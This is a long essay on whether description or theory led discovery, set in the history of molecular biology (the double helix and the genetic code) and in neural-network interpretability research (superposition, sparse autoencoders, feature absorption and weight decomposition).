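Watson and Crick used two kinds of physical reasoning. Crick had recently helped to work out the X-ray pattern a helix should produce. The strength of the spots in the nth row from the centre depends on a mathematical function whose first peak lies further out as n increases, so the strongest spots form an X. Anyone who knew this could recognise a helix at a glance. Watson and Crick also copied the chemist Linus Pauling's method of building scale models and rejecting any in which the atoms did not fit. The bond lengths and angles in these models came from years of measurements on simpler molecules, so the method also relied on a catalogue, though one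 from chemistry rather than natural history.

Chargaff's work shows why comparing species could matter even to physicists. As Strasser notes, Chargaff derived his regularities from several organisms, including humans, oxen, yeast and bacteria. In *E. coli*, the phage group's favourite host, each of the four bases makes up roughly a quarter of the total. A researcher who studied only *E. coli* could reasonably have concluded that DNA repeats the four bases in equal amounts, as many chemists had long believed. Such repetition would have made DNA useless for storing information. In human DNA, A and T each make up about 30 per cent, and G and C each about 20 per cent. Only a comparison of such figures shows that the proportions differ between species while A still matches T and G still matches C.

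It is less clear how much Watson and Crick needed the ratios to find the structure. Watson later said he discovered the pairs while moving cardboard shapes around on his desk, when he noticed that A with T has the same width as G with C. By that account, Chargaff's data did more to confirm the idea than to suggest it. But the data had led Watson and Crick to look for pairs, and gave them good reason to believe the result before anyone had tested it. A few species whose DNA differed in composition were enough for this, so they didn't need a large survey.

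### Twenty from sixty-four

The genetic code is the clearest test of the physicists' approach, because they tried to deduce it before anyone could read it. They wanted to work out how the four kinds of base in a gene specify the order of the twenty kinds of amino acid in a protein.

The cosmologist George Gamow proposed the first solution in 1954. Two bases allow only 16 combinations, too few for the twenty amino acids, so he supposed that each amino acid corresponds to three bases. Three bases allow 64 combinations, which is too many. In the version that *Genetic Coding* (Golomb, 1962) describes, Gamow reduced the number by supposing that the order of the three bases does not matter. That leaves four triplets with all bases the same, twelve with two the same and four with all different, for a total of twenty.

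Even the number twenty depended on some cataloguing. Proteins contain a few rare amino acids besides the usual ones, and different authors gave different lists. According to the National Library of Medicine's *Defining the Genetic Coding Problem, 1954-1957*, Watson and Crick compiled the list of twenty from biochemists' scattered and confused reports. In his Nobel lecture, reproduced with notes in Science in the Classroom's *Can Crick crack the code?*, Crick called it a striking generalisation that living things everywhere use the same twenty amino acids and the same four bases, and was surprised that biochemistry textbooks hardly ever mentioned it.

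Gamow's triplets overlapped, so that the second and third letters of one were the first and second of the next. If triplets do not overlap, nothing in a sequence such as GACCUG marks where one ends and the next begins, so a cell that started at the wrong letter would read the wrong message. (U takes the place of T in RNA, the working copy of a gene.) In *Comma-less Codes*, Crick, Griffith and Orgel (1956) suggested that the code might contain only triplets that make this mistake impossible. In Golomb's English example, if BAT and END are both in the code, then ATE and TEN cannot be, because both appear in BATEND.

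Crick and his two colleagues, who were theoretical chemists, then proved that such a code has at most twenty words:

1. AAA cannot be a word, because AAAAAA would contain it in the wrong places too. The same goes for CCC, GGG and UUU, which leaves 60 triplets.
2. If ABC is a word, then ABCABC can occur in a message. It contains BCA and CAB in the wrong places, so neither of these can be a word.
3. The 60 triplets fall into 20 sets of three that are related in this way, and each set can supply at most one word.

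They also showed that twenty is possible. One way is to order the bases alphabetically and allow only triplets whose middle letter comes later than the first and no earlier than the third. Two such triplets have C in the middle, six have G, and twelve have U, which makes twenty. No triplet that straddles two words can satisfy the rule. For instance, a triplet made of the last two letters of one word and the first letter of the next would need the first word's third letter to come after its second, which the rule forbids.

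The theory was very attractive because it explained a mysterious number exactly and solved a practical difficulty that any cell would seem to face. Delbrück was interested enough to get Golomb and other mathematicians to study such codes in general. But Crick and his colleagues were careful. They opened their paper with Bacon's remark that nature is many times subtler than argument, and ended it by saying that, whatever the theory's biological importance, "it makes a nice problem".

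The comma-free code was wrong, and Golomb gives one reason to have been suspicious of it. Almost any arbitrary restriction seems to reduce the 64 triplets to twenty, which he called "a persistent curse". Gamow's scheme and the comma-free code were incompatible, but both gave twenty, the only fact the theorists had for choosing among their many ideas.

### Reading the code a word at a time

In 1956 Gamow, Alexander Rich and Martynas Yčas printed every known protein sequence in four pages and used them to test hypothetical genetic codes. Crick had already shown that Gamow's original scheme did not fit the known sequences. But there were too many other ways to assign overlapping triplets to amino acids for theorists to test them all. Strasser quotes the computer pioneer Robert Ledley's estimate that a machine trying a million solutions per second since the Roman Empire would not have been close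 to finishing.

Brenner found a way to eliminate them together. In Web of Stories' *Overlapping triplet code*, a recorded interview, he explains that if neighbouring triplets share two letters, a string of four letters determines two neighbouring amino acids. There are 4⁴ = 256 such strings but 20 × 20 = 400 possible pairs of amino acids, so many of the pairs could never occur. Brenner had the full sequence of insulin and fragments of other proteins, some only two or three amino acids long. These sequences were too few to show that all 400 pairs occur, but he could argue statistically that a code excluding so many pairs was unlikely.

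Brenner's 1957 proof was stricter. In an overlapping code, only four triplets can follow any given triplet, because the next one adds only one new letter. An amino acid with 17 different neighbours on its right, for example, therefore needs at least five triplets of its own. Brenner calculated the minimum for each amino acid from the known sequences, and the total exceeded the 64 possible triplets.

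Neither the list nor the reasoning would have been enough by itself. Dayhoff's colleague Richard Eck had a larger collection and still got the overlap wrong. Strasser reports that Eck himself wrote that any rearrangement of such data "will produce some sort of pattern". Brenner's proof did not cover codes in which neighbouring triplets share only one letter. Virologists in Tübingen and Berkeley supplied evidence against these codes with a large collection of mutants. They treated the tobacco mosaic virus with nitrous acid, which alters single bases, and compared the mutants' proteins. Usually only one amino acid had changed. When two had changed, they were not neighbours, as they often would be if triplets overlapped.

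In 1961 Crick, Brenner, Leslie Barnett and Richard Watts-Tobin found out how cells keep their place when reading a gene. This was the phage group's style of work at its best. They used chemicals that add a base to a phage's gene or remove one. Removing a base is like removing a letter from THE FAT CAT ATE THE BIG RAT, a sentence of three-letter words. Without the F it becomes THE ATC ATA TET HEB IGR AT, and everything after the gap is nonsense. If the C of CAT and the A of ATE are also removed, it becomes THE ATA TTE THE BIG RAT, and the ending makes sense again. In the phage, one or two changes of the same kind destroyed the gene's function, but three close together often restored it. Cells must therefore start at a fixed point and read three bases at a time (or, much less probably, some multiple of three).

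They established this without sequencing a single gene or protein, but they relied on a collection of mutants. Seymour Benzer, another physicist who had moved to biology, had isolated well over a thousand mutants of the same phage and mapped them within a short stretch of DNA, so Crick's team knew the region thoroughly. Benzer's map counts as a catalogue here, though a very narrow one that covered one region of one virus.

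The result also shows that Crick and his colleagues had come close to the right answer in 1956. *Comma-less Codes* mentioned that a cell could simply begin at one end and fill each position in turn. Crick and his colleagues had no evidence for or against this idea, so they set it aside and pursued the more interesting mathematics.

Biochemists worked out what the triplets meant. Marshall Nirenberg and Heinrich Matthaei, at the US National Institutes of Health, were not part of Gamow's circle. In 1961 they added artificial RNA containing only U to an extract of *E. coli*, and the extract produced a chain made only of the amino acid phenylalanine. UUU evidently coded for phenylalanine, although it was one of the four triplets that Crick and his colleagues had excluded in the first step of their proof.

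Biochemists filled in the rest of the table over the next five years. At first they could often tell which bases a triplet contained but not their order. For example, a random mixture of U and C led the extract to use proline, leucine and serine as well as phenylalanine. Collections of sequences helped narrow the possibilities. If a mutation that changes one base replaces phenylalanine with another amino acid, that amino acid must have one of the nine triplets that differ from UUU by one letter. Severo Ochoa used the tobacco mosaic mutants in this way. Thomas Jukes suggested further assignments in 1962 from 48 amino acid changes in a wide range of species.

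In the genetic code, 61 triplets stand for amino acids and three mean "stop". Leucine, serine and arginine have six triplets each, while methionine and tryptophan have one. No simple rule produces this arrangement. Crick (1968) suggested that this is because the code at first covered only a few amino acids, added others when they gave organisms an advantage, and then froze. Once a cell makes thousands of proteins with a code, almost any change to it will spoil many of them at once. Triplets that differ by one letter often stand for chemically similar amino acids, so the code is not wholly arbitrary. But if the code just happened to stop adding amino acids at twenty, nobody could have derived that number from an argument about how best to avoid misreading.

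The theorists did better when they asked what a cell must contain for any code to work. In 1955 Crick argued that a nucleic acid had no obvious way to distinguish similar amino acids by shape, so the cell probably used small adaptor molecules, each of which would attach to an amino acid at one end and recognise its triplet at the other. Paul Zamecnik and Mahlon Hoagland found such molecules, now called transfer RNA, within a few years, though Crick's argument had not prompted their work. Golomb also credits Gamow with recognising and stating the coding problem. He expected mathematicians and experimenters to converge on the answer by proposing models and discarding those that failed, but the experimenters determined the code directly.

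### Who founded molecular biology?

The idea that physicists founded the field comes in large part from the phage group's own account. In 1966 John Cairns, Gunther Stent and Watson edited *Phage and the Origins of Molecular Biology*, a volume of recollections for Delbrück's sixtieth birthday. Two years later Stent described the early years as a romantic period, in which Delbrück and others looked for a paradox that would force them to revise physics. He admitted that they never found one; cells copy DNA using ordinary chemical bonds.

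John Kendrew, who had used X-rays to work out the structure of a protein, complained in a review of the volume that it left out people like him. He thought molecular biology came from both the phage group's interest in information and the crystallographers' interest in structure. Perutz, who shared a Nobel Prize with Kendrew, was defending the same tradition when he criticised Schrödinger. The participants on both sides were writing about their own place in history, though this does not make Kendrew or Perutz wrong.

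Historians have mostly spread the credit more widely. Olby (1990), in *The Molecular Revolution in Biology*, says the novelty lay in combining structural research with the study of genetic mechanisms, and describes the discipline as a fusion of specialisms. Michel Morange, in *A History of Molecular Biology*, traces it to an encounter between genetics and biochemistry. Keller (1990), in *Physics and the emergence of molecular biology*, calls its history one of "cognitive and political synergy". On this view, physicists brought prestige as well as ideas, which may explain why people remember their part so well.

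These accounts agree that physicists were important but disagree about what they contributed. *The Comparative and the Exemplary* (Strasser and de Chadarevian, 2011) is more relevant here because it extends Strasser's argument about collecting in laboratories to the early molecular biologists, including those who were rudest about natural history.

The evidence from the genetic code and Chargaff's comparison of species both support their argument, but it does not apply equally to everything the physicists did. Luria and Delbrück compared 87 cultures of one strain that they had grown themselves, which are not a natural history collection. Crick's conclusion about triplets depended on Benzer's mutants, but not on comparing species. The story that physicists needed no catalogue is a legend, but it would also be a mistake to count every list of results as natural history.

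### What the counterexample refutes

The physicists' work refutes the idea that every new subject must begin with its own broad survey. Luria and Delbrück studied one strain of bacteria and one phage, and showed that bacteria mutate. They succeeded partly because they had a theory of what the variation between cultures should look like. But the concept of mutation itself came from people who had collected a great many plants and flies, which limits the refutation. It shows only that a subject can skip the survey if a neighbouring one has already produced a theory that applies to it.

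These cases do not refute the claim that description enabled theory. The classification of pneumonia bacteria, Chargaff's ratios and the lists of protein sequences all contributed, and some of the theories would have been much harder to establish without them. But these catalogues were small. Brenner could rule out a vast number of possible codes with four pages of sequences because he had worked out exactly which feature of them would be decisive. This fits badly with the advice to postpone theory until the catalogue is large.

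The order of data and theory also varied. Most of the data for the double helix existed before the theory. But theorists proposed detailed schemes for the genetic code when biochemists had completely sequenced only one protein and nobody had sequenced a gene. Their schemes were wrong, but they were specific enough for Brenner to test.

Physical reasoning worked best on questions that general laws could settle, such as how long a molecule lasts, what diffraction pattern a helix makes or how rare events are distributed. It failed when the answer depended on the accidents of evolution and had to be found by observation. The theorists could not tell in advance which sort of question they were facing. For example, there seemed to be a reason why proteins are built from twenty amino acids.

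Delbrück's strategy of choosing a simple organism also didn't always work. From the 1950s he spent much of his career on *Phycomyces*, a fungus that bends towards light, hoping it would be as useful for studying the senses as phages had been for studying heredity. He and his students learned a good deal about the fungus, but it never proved as useful as phages.

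## In what order has interpretability itself advanced?

Interpretability now has enough history to serve as a fourth case. That history is short but well documented, because researchers published quickly and often explained what had prompted their work. When they described what single neurons respond to, they kept finding neurons that respond to several unrelated things. Much of the field's work grew out of this problem, which researchers have spent about ten years trying to deal with.

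Sharkey divides the history of interpretability into two "waves", the first from about 2012 to 2021 and the second beginning in 2022. He thinks the second had reached a crisis by 2025. He helped to develop the method he proposes as a solution, so he is not neutral, but his dates are useful.

### Neurons with several jobs

At the start of the first wave, some deep learning researchers doubted that anyone would find interesting structure inside a network. According to Sharkey, finding and documenting such structure was therefore a respectable contribution in itself. In 2013, for example, Matthew Zeiler and Rob Fergus published pictures of what made the units in an image classifier respond, layer by layer. The work on curve detectors in InceptionV1 came towards the end of the first wave.

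Other neurons in InceptionV1 were harder to describe. *Zoom In* reports one that responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cats' legs. Researchers call such neurons polysemantic. Anh Nguyen and colleagues had noticed some in 2016, and by 2018 Olah was warning that they were a serious obstacle. They are hard to catalogue, and they make circuits ambiguous. If a polysemantic neuron excites a later one, the connection may exist because of the cats, the cars or both.

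Superposition was the most popular explanation. A network that represents more features than it has neurons can't have a separate neuron for each feature, so most neurons will help represent several. Sharkey traces the idea in deep learning to a 2016 blog post by Gabriel Goh, and says Olah and colleagues were probably the first to use it to explain polysemantic neurons, in 2018. But neuroscientists had been reporting neurons with mixed responses since perhaps 1998. In 1997 Bruno Olshausen and David Field had suggested that the visual cortex uses sparse coding, representing each image as a combination of a few patterns from a dictionary. The dictionary can hold more patterns than the image has dimensions.

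Sanjeev Arora and colleagues reached a similar idea by studying word embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent words. In 2016 they argued that the embedding of an ambiguous word such as "tie" is roughly a weighted sum of embeddings for its separate meanings. They gave a mathematical reason to expect this and used sparse coding to recover the meanings. They did this without a catalogue of neurons, which is good evidence that nobody needed one to think of superposition.

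### Five features in two dimensions

Nobody had clearly demonstrated superposition in a neural network until Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, trained very small networks on artificial data. They knew what the features were because they had invented them. Each input x is a list of n feature values. The network multiplies it by a matrix W to compress it into m numbers, where m is smaller than n, and then tries to recover the original list:

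x′ = ReLU(WᵀWx + b).

ReLU turns negative numbers into zero, and b is a list of adjustable constants. The columns of W are the directions that represent the features.

In one experiment, the network had to store five features of varying importance in two dimensions. When the features were nearly always present, it gave the two most important ones perpendicular directions and ignored the rest. When each feature was absent 80 per cent of the time, it stored four of them in two pairs, with the two features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90 per cent, it stored all five, arranged as a pentagon.

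To see how a pentagon can work, suppose that five arrows of length 1, labelled A to E in order, point to the corners of a regular pentagon. Neighbouring arrows are 72° apart, so they overlap by cos 72°, or about 0.31. Arrows that are not neighbours are 144° apart and overlap by cos 144°, or about −0.81. When a feature is present with a value of 1, it adds 1 to its own reading and its overlap to each of the others:

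| Features present | A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.00 | 0.31 | −0.81 | −0.81 | 0.31 |
| A and B | 1.31 | 1.31 | −0.50 | −1.62 | −0.50 |
| A and C | 0.19 | 0.62 | 0.19 | −0.50 | −0.50 |

If the network subtracts 0.31 from every reading and turns negative results into zero, then when only A is present, A keeps a reading of 0.69 and all the others become zero. (The network can lengthen the arrows to make up for the loss.) The readings are also correct when A and B are present together. But if A and C are present, their readings both fall to zero and B, which is absent, is left with 0.31. Half of the ten possible pairs give wrong readings in this way.

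These errors matter less when features are rare. If each of the five features is present half the time, independently of the others, 84 per cent of the inputs with at least one feature have more than one. That share falls to 20 per cent if each is present a tenth of the time, and to 2 per cent if each is present a hundredth of the time. The network can then represent three extra features and rarely make these errors.

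Elhage and colleagues describe this as a balance between the benefit of representing a feature and the harm from interference. In a network without ReLU, the harm always outweighs the benefit of storing more features than there are dimensions. Large networks have far more room for features than a pentagon does, because the number of nearly perpendicular directions grows exponentially with the number of dimensions.

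This was a theory in the sense used here, because it explained polysemantic neurons and made new predictions. For two features and one dimension, Elhage and colleagues calculated how rare and how important the features must be for superposition to be beneficial, and the trained networks switched to it abruptly at about the predicted point. They also reasoned that overlapping features would make a network more vulnerable to small, deliberate changes to its input. In their toy networks, this vulnerability more than tripled as superposition formed.

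They were much less sure about real networks, and thought the neat geometry might be partly specific to the toy model. Some researchers, including Cammarata, still doubt that superposition explains what they see.

Elhage and colleagues got their problem from the first wave's catalogue, but they used very little of it. A few well-described polysemantic neurons would have been enough. Luria and Delbrück similarly did not need a survey of bacteria.

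Other theorists have since developed the toy model without waiting for better descriptions of real networks. *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (2025) trains versions with 1,000 features and reports that a network tends either to represent a feature fully or to leave it out, favouring the more frequent ones. *Emergent phases of superposition* (2026) makes all features equally important and distinguishes networks that represent all of them from those that represent only some.

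### Catalogues with millions of entries

If activations are sums of a few directions from a large dictionary, it should be possible to recover the dictionary from them. Several groups tried this in 2022 and 2023 with sparse autoencoders. Researchers train a sparse autoencoder to minimize both the error in reconstructing the activations and the number of dictionary entries it uses for each input (or an approximation of that number). The second term is called the sparsity penalty.

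The catalogues grew quickly, and by 2024 OpenAI had trained a dictionary of 16 million entries on a single layer of GPT-4. Researchers used language models to describe the entries. The OpenAI dictionary still left a lot out. When OpenAI's researchers replaced the layer's activations with the dictionary's reconstruction of them, GPT-4 predicted text only as well as a model trained with a tenth of the computing power.

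The theory of superposition does not specify how many entries a dictionary should have, and the number chosen turned out to affect what the entries are. In 2023 Trenton Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic found a feature for base64, a way of writing computer data as text. In a larger dictionary, it split into three features, for letters, digits and encoded ordinary text. Researchers call this feature splitting. It would be harmless if larger dictionaries only added detail, as larger-scale maps do.

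Larger dictionaries can also contain entries that smaller ones lack. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) compared eight dictionaries, ranging from 768 to 98,304 entries, for the same layer of GPT-2 small, an early language model. They moved entries from larger dictionaries into smaller ones and measured the error. An entry that lowered the error had probably supplied something missing, while one that raised it had probably duplicated something already there. Of the 1,536 entries in the second-smallest dictionary, 657 had no close counterpart in the smallest, including one that responded to the phrase "make sure".

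So small dictionaries are incomplete, but many entries in large ones are combinations of simpler features. Suppose a network represents three colours and three shapes. Six entries are enough to describe any coloured shape, but each description uses two of them. A dictionary with nine entries, one for each combination such as "blue square", uses only one at a time, so it incurs a smaller sparsity penalty even though it contains no new information.

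To check whether this happens in practice, Leask and colleagues trained a second sparse autoencoder on the 49,152 directions in one of their dictionaries. It broke an entry for Albert Einstein into parts that included scientists, famous people, Germany and words starting with a capital E. They then gave a language model the descriptions of an entry's parts and asked which of five entries the parts belonged to. It chose correctly 73 per cent of the time, compared with 20 per cent by chance. But the parts accounted for only about 55 per cent of the variation among the directions, so the entries were not just combinations of a smaller set of parts. Leask and colleagues concluded that no dictionary size gives a unique and complete list of basic features, and recommended choosing a size to suit the task.

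### The word "short"

Feature absorption is harder to notice than splitting. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) examined a dictionary for Gemma 2 2B, a small Google language model. One entry seemed to represent words starting with S. It responded to most of them, but not to "short", although the model could spell "short". A separate entry for the word "short" responded instead. Its direction pointed towards "starts with S" only about a fifth as much as the main entry's did, but it responded about five times as strongly, so it contributed a similar amount of that information. When Chanin and colleagues removed the "starts with S" part of its direction, disabling the entry no longer affected the model's spelling.

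Chanin and colleagues reproduced absorption with four invented features. When the features occurred independently, a sparse autoencoder recovered all four perfectly. They then made one feature occur only when another did, as "short" occurs only with "starts with S". The autoencoder merged the general feature into the entry for the specific one, and stopped using the general entry whenever the specific feature was present. They proved that this lowers the quantity the autoencoder is trained to minimise, because it uses one entry where an accurate description needs two. They found absorption in every language-model dictionary they tested, including hundreds that other people had published.

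Here a catalogue produced a puzzle, and a simple theory explained it. The theory also gave reason to trust the catalogue less, because it traced the gaps to the rule for making entries. For example, someone using an entry to detect deception could test it on many examples and still not know which cases a more specific entry had absorbed.

### An artificial classification?

Sparse autoencoders favour descriptions that use few features. This rule is useful, but it can divide things that belong together, such as "short" and the other words that start with S. Linnaeus's method of classifying plants by counting stamens was also useful, but it separated sage from mint. Botanists could check his classes against stems and leaves, whereas it is less obvious what to compare a dictionary of features with.

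One possibility is to compare a dictionary with another dictionary. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained two dictionaries of 32,768 entries each on the same layer of Pythia 160M, a small language model. They used the same data in the same order and changed only the random starting values. When they paired the entries to make the pairs as similar as possible, only 42 per cent had a close match. With nine dictionaries, about 35 per cent of the entries in a typical one appeared in none of the others. Two dictionaries of about 131,000 entries each, trained on a larger model, Llama 3 8B, shared only 30 per cent of their entries.

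At least one of the unmatched entries was meaningful. It responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its description predicted its responses well. Researchers who had trained only the dictionary containing this entry would have had no reason to doubt it, even though they would not have found it by training only the other dictionary.

Later evidence is more encouraging. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 dictionaries on one layer of GPT-2 and found that, on average, an entry had a close match in about 75 per cent of the other runs. Most entries recurred in nearly all the runs or in almost none. The study used a similar matching criterion to Paulo and Belrose's, but its dictionaries were half the size of their Pythia ones.

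Gerasimov and colleagues disabled randomly chosen stable entries in one test and four times as many unstable ones in another, because unstable entries respond less often. Disabling the stable entries still harmed the model's predictions far more. The unstable entries tended to respond to fragments of words and to punctuation. Although they rarely recurred individually, as a group they covered much the same region of the space of activations in every run. Their differences between runs seem roughly like those between two accurate maps of the same field whose grids point in different directions.

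These results suggest that a dictionary is partly natural and partly artificial. But agreement between runs shows only that an entry does not depend on the starting numbers. Every run uses a similar sparsity rule, so an error caused by the rule may appear in all of them. For example, absorption could produce an entry that recurs 96 times out of 96 and still fails to respond to "short". The disabling test is better evidence, because the entries were not chosen for their effect on the model's predictions. But it shows only that stable entries affect predictions more, not that their boundaries are in the right places.

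### Two discoveries in very small networks

Other researchers made progress without large catalogues. In 2021 Elhage, Olah and others at Anthropic worked out a mathematical description of small transformers. Transformers, the kind of network behind most language models, contain attention heads, which move information from earlier words to later ones. The researchers removed the layers between the heads and rewrote what remained as a sum of separate paths from input to output. They could then describe each head with two matrices, one that determines which earlier words the head attends to and one that determines what it copies from them.

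This let the researchers ask what two layers of heads can do that one can't. A head in the first layer can add to each word a record of the word before it. A head in the second layer can then search for a record that matches the current word. Suppose a text has mentioned Ada Lovelace and has just reached the word "Ada" again. The second head finds "Lovelace", because its record contains "Ada", and makes it more likely to come next. The researchers found heads of this kind in a trained two-layer model and called them induction heads.

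The researchers found induction heads by combining the mathematics with inspection of trained models. The mathematics showed them how heads in different layers could work together. A survey followed in 2022, when Catherine Olsson and colleagues looked for induction heads in more than thirty models, some much larger than those studied earlier. They found that the heads typically form during a short period early in training, when the model abruptly becomes better at using earlier parts of its input.

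Work on modular addition, the clock arithmetic described earlier, went in the other direction. Researchers at OpenAI had reported grokking, a sudden late improvement, in small networks trained on such problems. Neel Nanda and colleagues trained a network to add on a clock with 113 hours, noticed regular waves in its weights and worked out how it used them. To add a and b, it gives each possible answer c a score close to the sum of

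cos(2πk(a + b − c)/113)

over five values of k. Every term equals 1 when c is the right answer. With a single k, some wrong answers would score cos(2π/113), or about 0.998, which is nearly as high. But different values of k favour different wrong answers, so only the right one does well on all five.

Nanda and colleagues could then measure how much of this method the network had learned at each point in training. The network had started learning it gradually well before it began to answer new problems correctly, so the sudden improvement in its answers did not mean it had learned the method suddenly. Theorists took up the result, and in 2023 Depen Morwani and colleagues proved that, for a simple type of network, the solution that separates right answers from wrong ones by the widest margin must use such waves.

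Description clearly came before theory in this case, but Nanda and colleagues described one network completely instead of surveying many. They could also recognise the waves because mathematicians have analysed waves for two centuries. Nanda's description was correct for his network, but Ziqian Zhong and colleagues soon found that some networks trained on the same problem use a different method. As with *E. coli* and the elephant, a finding about one example had to be checked in others.

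### Taking the weights apart

Sharkey proposed parameter decomposition to address the problem with dictionaries. He expected the number of pieces to be limited, unlike the number of dictionary entries, because the pieces have to add up to the network's original weights. In 2025 he described the method as an early idea that nobody had yet made work at scale.

He and his colleagues have since applied it to a small but complete language model. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) splits the 24 main weight matrices of a four-layer, 67-million-weight model into very simple matrices, each of which reads one direction in its input and writes one direction in its output. The method could have used 38,912 of these pieces but needed only about 10,000, of which about 205 were active for a typical word or part of a word.

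During training, a second network predicts which pieces the model needs for each input. An adversary then searches for the most damaging way to switch off the others, wholly or partly, and training adjusts the pieces so that the model's output changes as little as possible. This discourages splitting one mechanism into many narrow near-copies. If there were a dozen copies and only one was marked as needed, the adversary could leave several of the others on, and their combined effect would spoil the output.

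Bushnaq and colleagues tested this by repeating the procedure with half, twice and four times as many pieces available. The number in use, counted slightly differently, stayed between 6,500 and 7,000. In two kinds of transcoder, which are sparse dictionaries trained to imitate a layer's computation, the number of entries in use grew almost in proportion to the number available.

Bushnaq and colleagues also found that the attention head, the unit researchers usually use to catalogue attention, may be artificial. Many models have a "previous token head" that attends to the previous word. In the model they studied, a pair of pieces spread across several heads did much of this. When they removed one of the pair, attention to recent words fell sharply.

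The catalogue is far from complete. With only the pieces marked as needed, the model performed about as well as the original had after 8 to 12 per cent of its training. It held up when an adversarial search for a damaging combination ran for 20 steps, but not when the search ran for 160. Some pieces also seemed to do two unrelated jobs, which was the original problem with polysemantic neurons.

A newer method combines weights and activations. In *Weights Read and Write Features*, Cao, Pruinelli and Thai (2026) point out that a weight matrix can be taken apart in many ways, and that one cannot tell from the weights alone which is right. They therefore pair each piece with a feature of the activations that it reads or writes. They tested one matrix from each of three models, the largest being Qwen-3-8B, with about 8 billion weights. They gave a language model four examples that activated a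 piece and one that did not belong, and asked it to find the odd one out. For Qwen, it succeeded 57 per cent of the time with their method and 22 per cent with the method of Bushnaq and colleagues, where guessing would give 20 per cent. Cao and colleagues ran this comparison themselves, on much larger models than Bushnaq and colleagues had used, but it suggests that the older method does not scale easily.

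Cao and colleagues achieved this partly by giving up what had made weights attractive. They dropped the requirement that the pieces add up to the original weights, along with the tests that switch pieces off in combination, because these gave mixed or worse results. They also limit how many pieces can be active, much as sparse autoencoders do. Sharkey's argument that the pieces could not split indefinitely therefore no longer applies. Their decomposition of GPT-2 small has 442,368 pieces. They show that a transcoder can be seen as a special case of parameter decomposition, which supports Adam Shai's suspicion that working with weights was less of a departure than it seemed.

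### Where the story starts

Whether description or theory came first in interpretability depends heavily on the starting date. A history that begins in 2012 supports the view that description comes first, because researchers spent about ten years documenting what units respond to, ran into polysemantic neurons and then looked for an explanation. Starting with Olshausen and Field in the 1990s supports the opposite view, since the explanation and the mathematics behind sparse autoencoders existed before anyone had described a unit in a deep image classifier. Sharkey finds it curious that polysemantic neurons caused a crisis, when neuroscientists already took mixed responses for granted. Theory also comes first if the history begins in 2022, because *Toy Models of Superposition* prompted the search for a method that researchers then used to fill the catalogues.

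The steps built on one another. The neurons gave theorists a problem, and the resulting theory encouraged researchers to build sparse autoencoders. The autoencoders' dictionaries revealed splitting and absorption. A toy model explained absorption, and both problems gave researchers reasons to try decomposing the weights. Since 2022, each of these exchanges has taken no more than a few years. This pattern fits the view that cataloguing and theory advance together better than it fits the other two views. The first wave fits that view less well, because the researchers describing networks worked for most of a decade with little theory of their own. The work on induction heads and modular addition shows that the exchange can begin with either description or theory and needs only a very small catalogue.

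How much theory the field has produced is also open to dispute. Superposition explains how a network can fit many features into a small space, but not why it has those features rather than others. Theorists can explain why a network learns waves for modular addition, but they have no comparable explanation for catalogued features such as "Einstein" or "make sure". Someone who counts only explanations of that kind as theory would say that interpretability has so far produced catalogues of features, some good mathematics about how networks store them, and no equivalent of common descent. By that definition, it is too early to say whether description or theory came first.

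## What the biological cases imply for the order of interpretability work

Interpretability researchers have to spend next year's money before anyone can answer that question. The biological cases they might look to for guidance are a biased sample, because failed catalogues and failed theories are seldom remembered.

Looking only at successful projects can be misleading. Suppose that 1,000 research projects began with a catalogue and 20 of them led to a great discovery, while 100 began with a theory and five of them did. The projects that began with a theory were more than twice as likely to succeed (5 per cent against 2 per cent), but a historian who looked only at the 25 discoveries would find that 80 per cent began with a catalogue.

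Nobody knows how often descriptive or theoretical work succeeds, because too few failures are on record. The known ones were recorded because they happened close to a success. For example, Bacon's followers filled their natural histories with descriptions of dung heaps, and Crick proved an elegant theorem about a genetic code that no organism uses.

The successful cases can still refute a universal rule and show how a catalogue helped. When Gould examined Darwin's finches, he could rely on older descriptions because birds had not changed since those descriptions were written. Whether a catalogue of network features could help in the same way depends on how networks differ from birds.

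### How networks differ from organisms

Darwin argued for evolution without knowing how inheritance works, and had to infer the process from its results. People who study neural networks chose the training process themselves, and as Simon and colleagues put it, "nothing about the learning process is hidden". Potts (2025), in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, concludes that networks should be much easier to understand than living things, and that AI researchers should be at least as ambitious as biologists.

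This difference favours theory, because a theorist can try to derive what training will produce. But the result depends on the data as well as the training rule, which limits this advantage. Hoogland (2025), in *Singular Learning Theory and AI Safety*, points out that one architecture trained on different data gives completely different models, while different architectures trained on the same data often learn similar representations. Simon and colleagues admit that nobody has a simple description of natural data. A theorist who wants to explain why a model has a feature for Albert Einstein may therefore need a better catalogue of text more than one of features.

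Experiments on networks are also exact. Claude Bernard found sugar in the wrong vein because blood had leaked when he opened the animal, whereas a researcher who disables part of a network damages nothing else by accident. Ayonrinde and Jaburi note that anyone can repeat the experiment perfectly. This also favours theory, because a hypothesis is more useful when researchers can test it the same afternoon, and they have less need to store up observations that anyone can make on demand. But an exact experiment can still be hard to interpret. Nanda, Smith and colleagues list self-repair among the obstacles to reverse-engineering. When a researcher disables one component, others may compensate, so the disabled component seems less important than it is.

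Nobody can rerun the evolution of life to see whether the same genetic code would result. This is partly why Gamow and Crick could not tell whether the code's use of twenty amino acids followed from a principle or was an accident. But a researcher can train a small network fifty times from different random weights. Whatever appears in every run probably has a general explanation, while whatever appears in only one or two may be an accident, which is better to record than to try to explain. Repeated training therefore helps theorists choose questions they may be able to answer. It helps much less with the largest models, which are too expensive to train fifty times.

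The strongest argument against cataloguing is that AI models are short-lived. A botanist can still use a flora from 1800, but AI companies replace their leading models within months. *SAEScientist-Bench* (Tan, He and colleagues, 2026) tested how well AI agents could search a dictionary of features from Gemma 2 9B, which Google had released in 2024.

A catalogue keeps its value if its entries also describe later models, and Simon and colleagues collect some evidence that they might. Networks with different designs and starting weights often develop similar representations, and the similarity grows as models improve. Two very different kinds of image generator produce nearly identical pictures from the same random noise. But how similar two networks appear depends on the measure, and researchers have not agreed on one.

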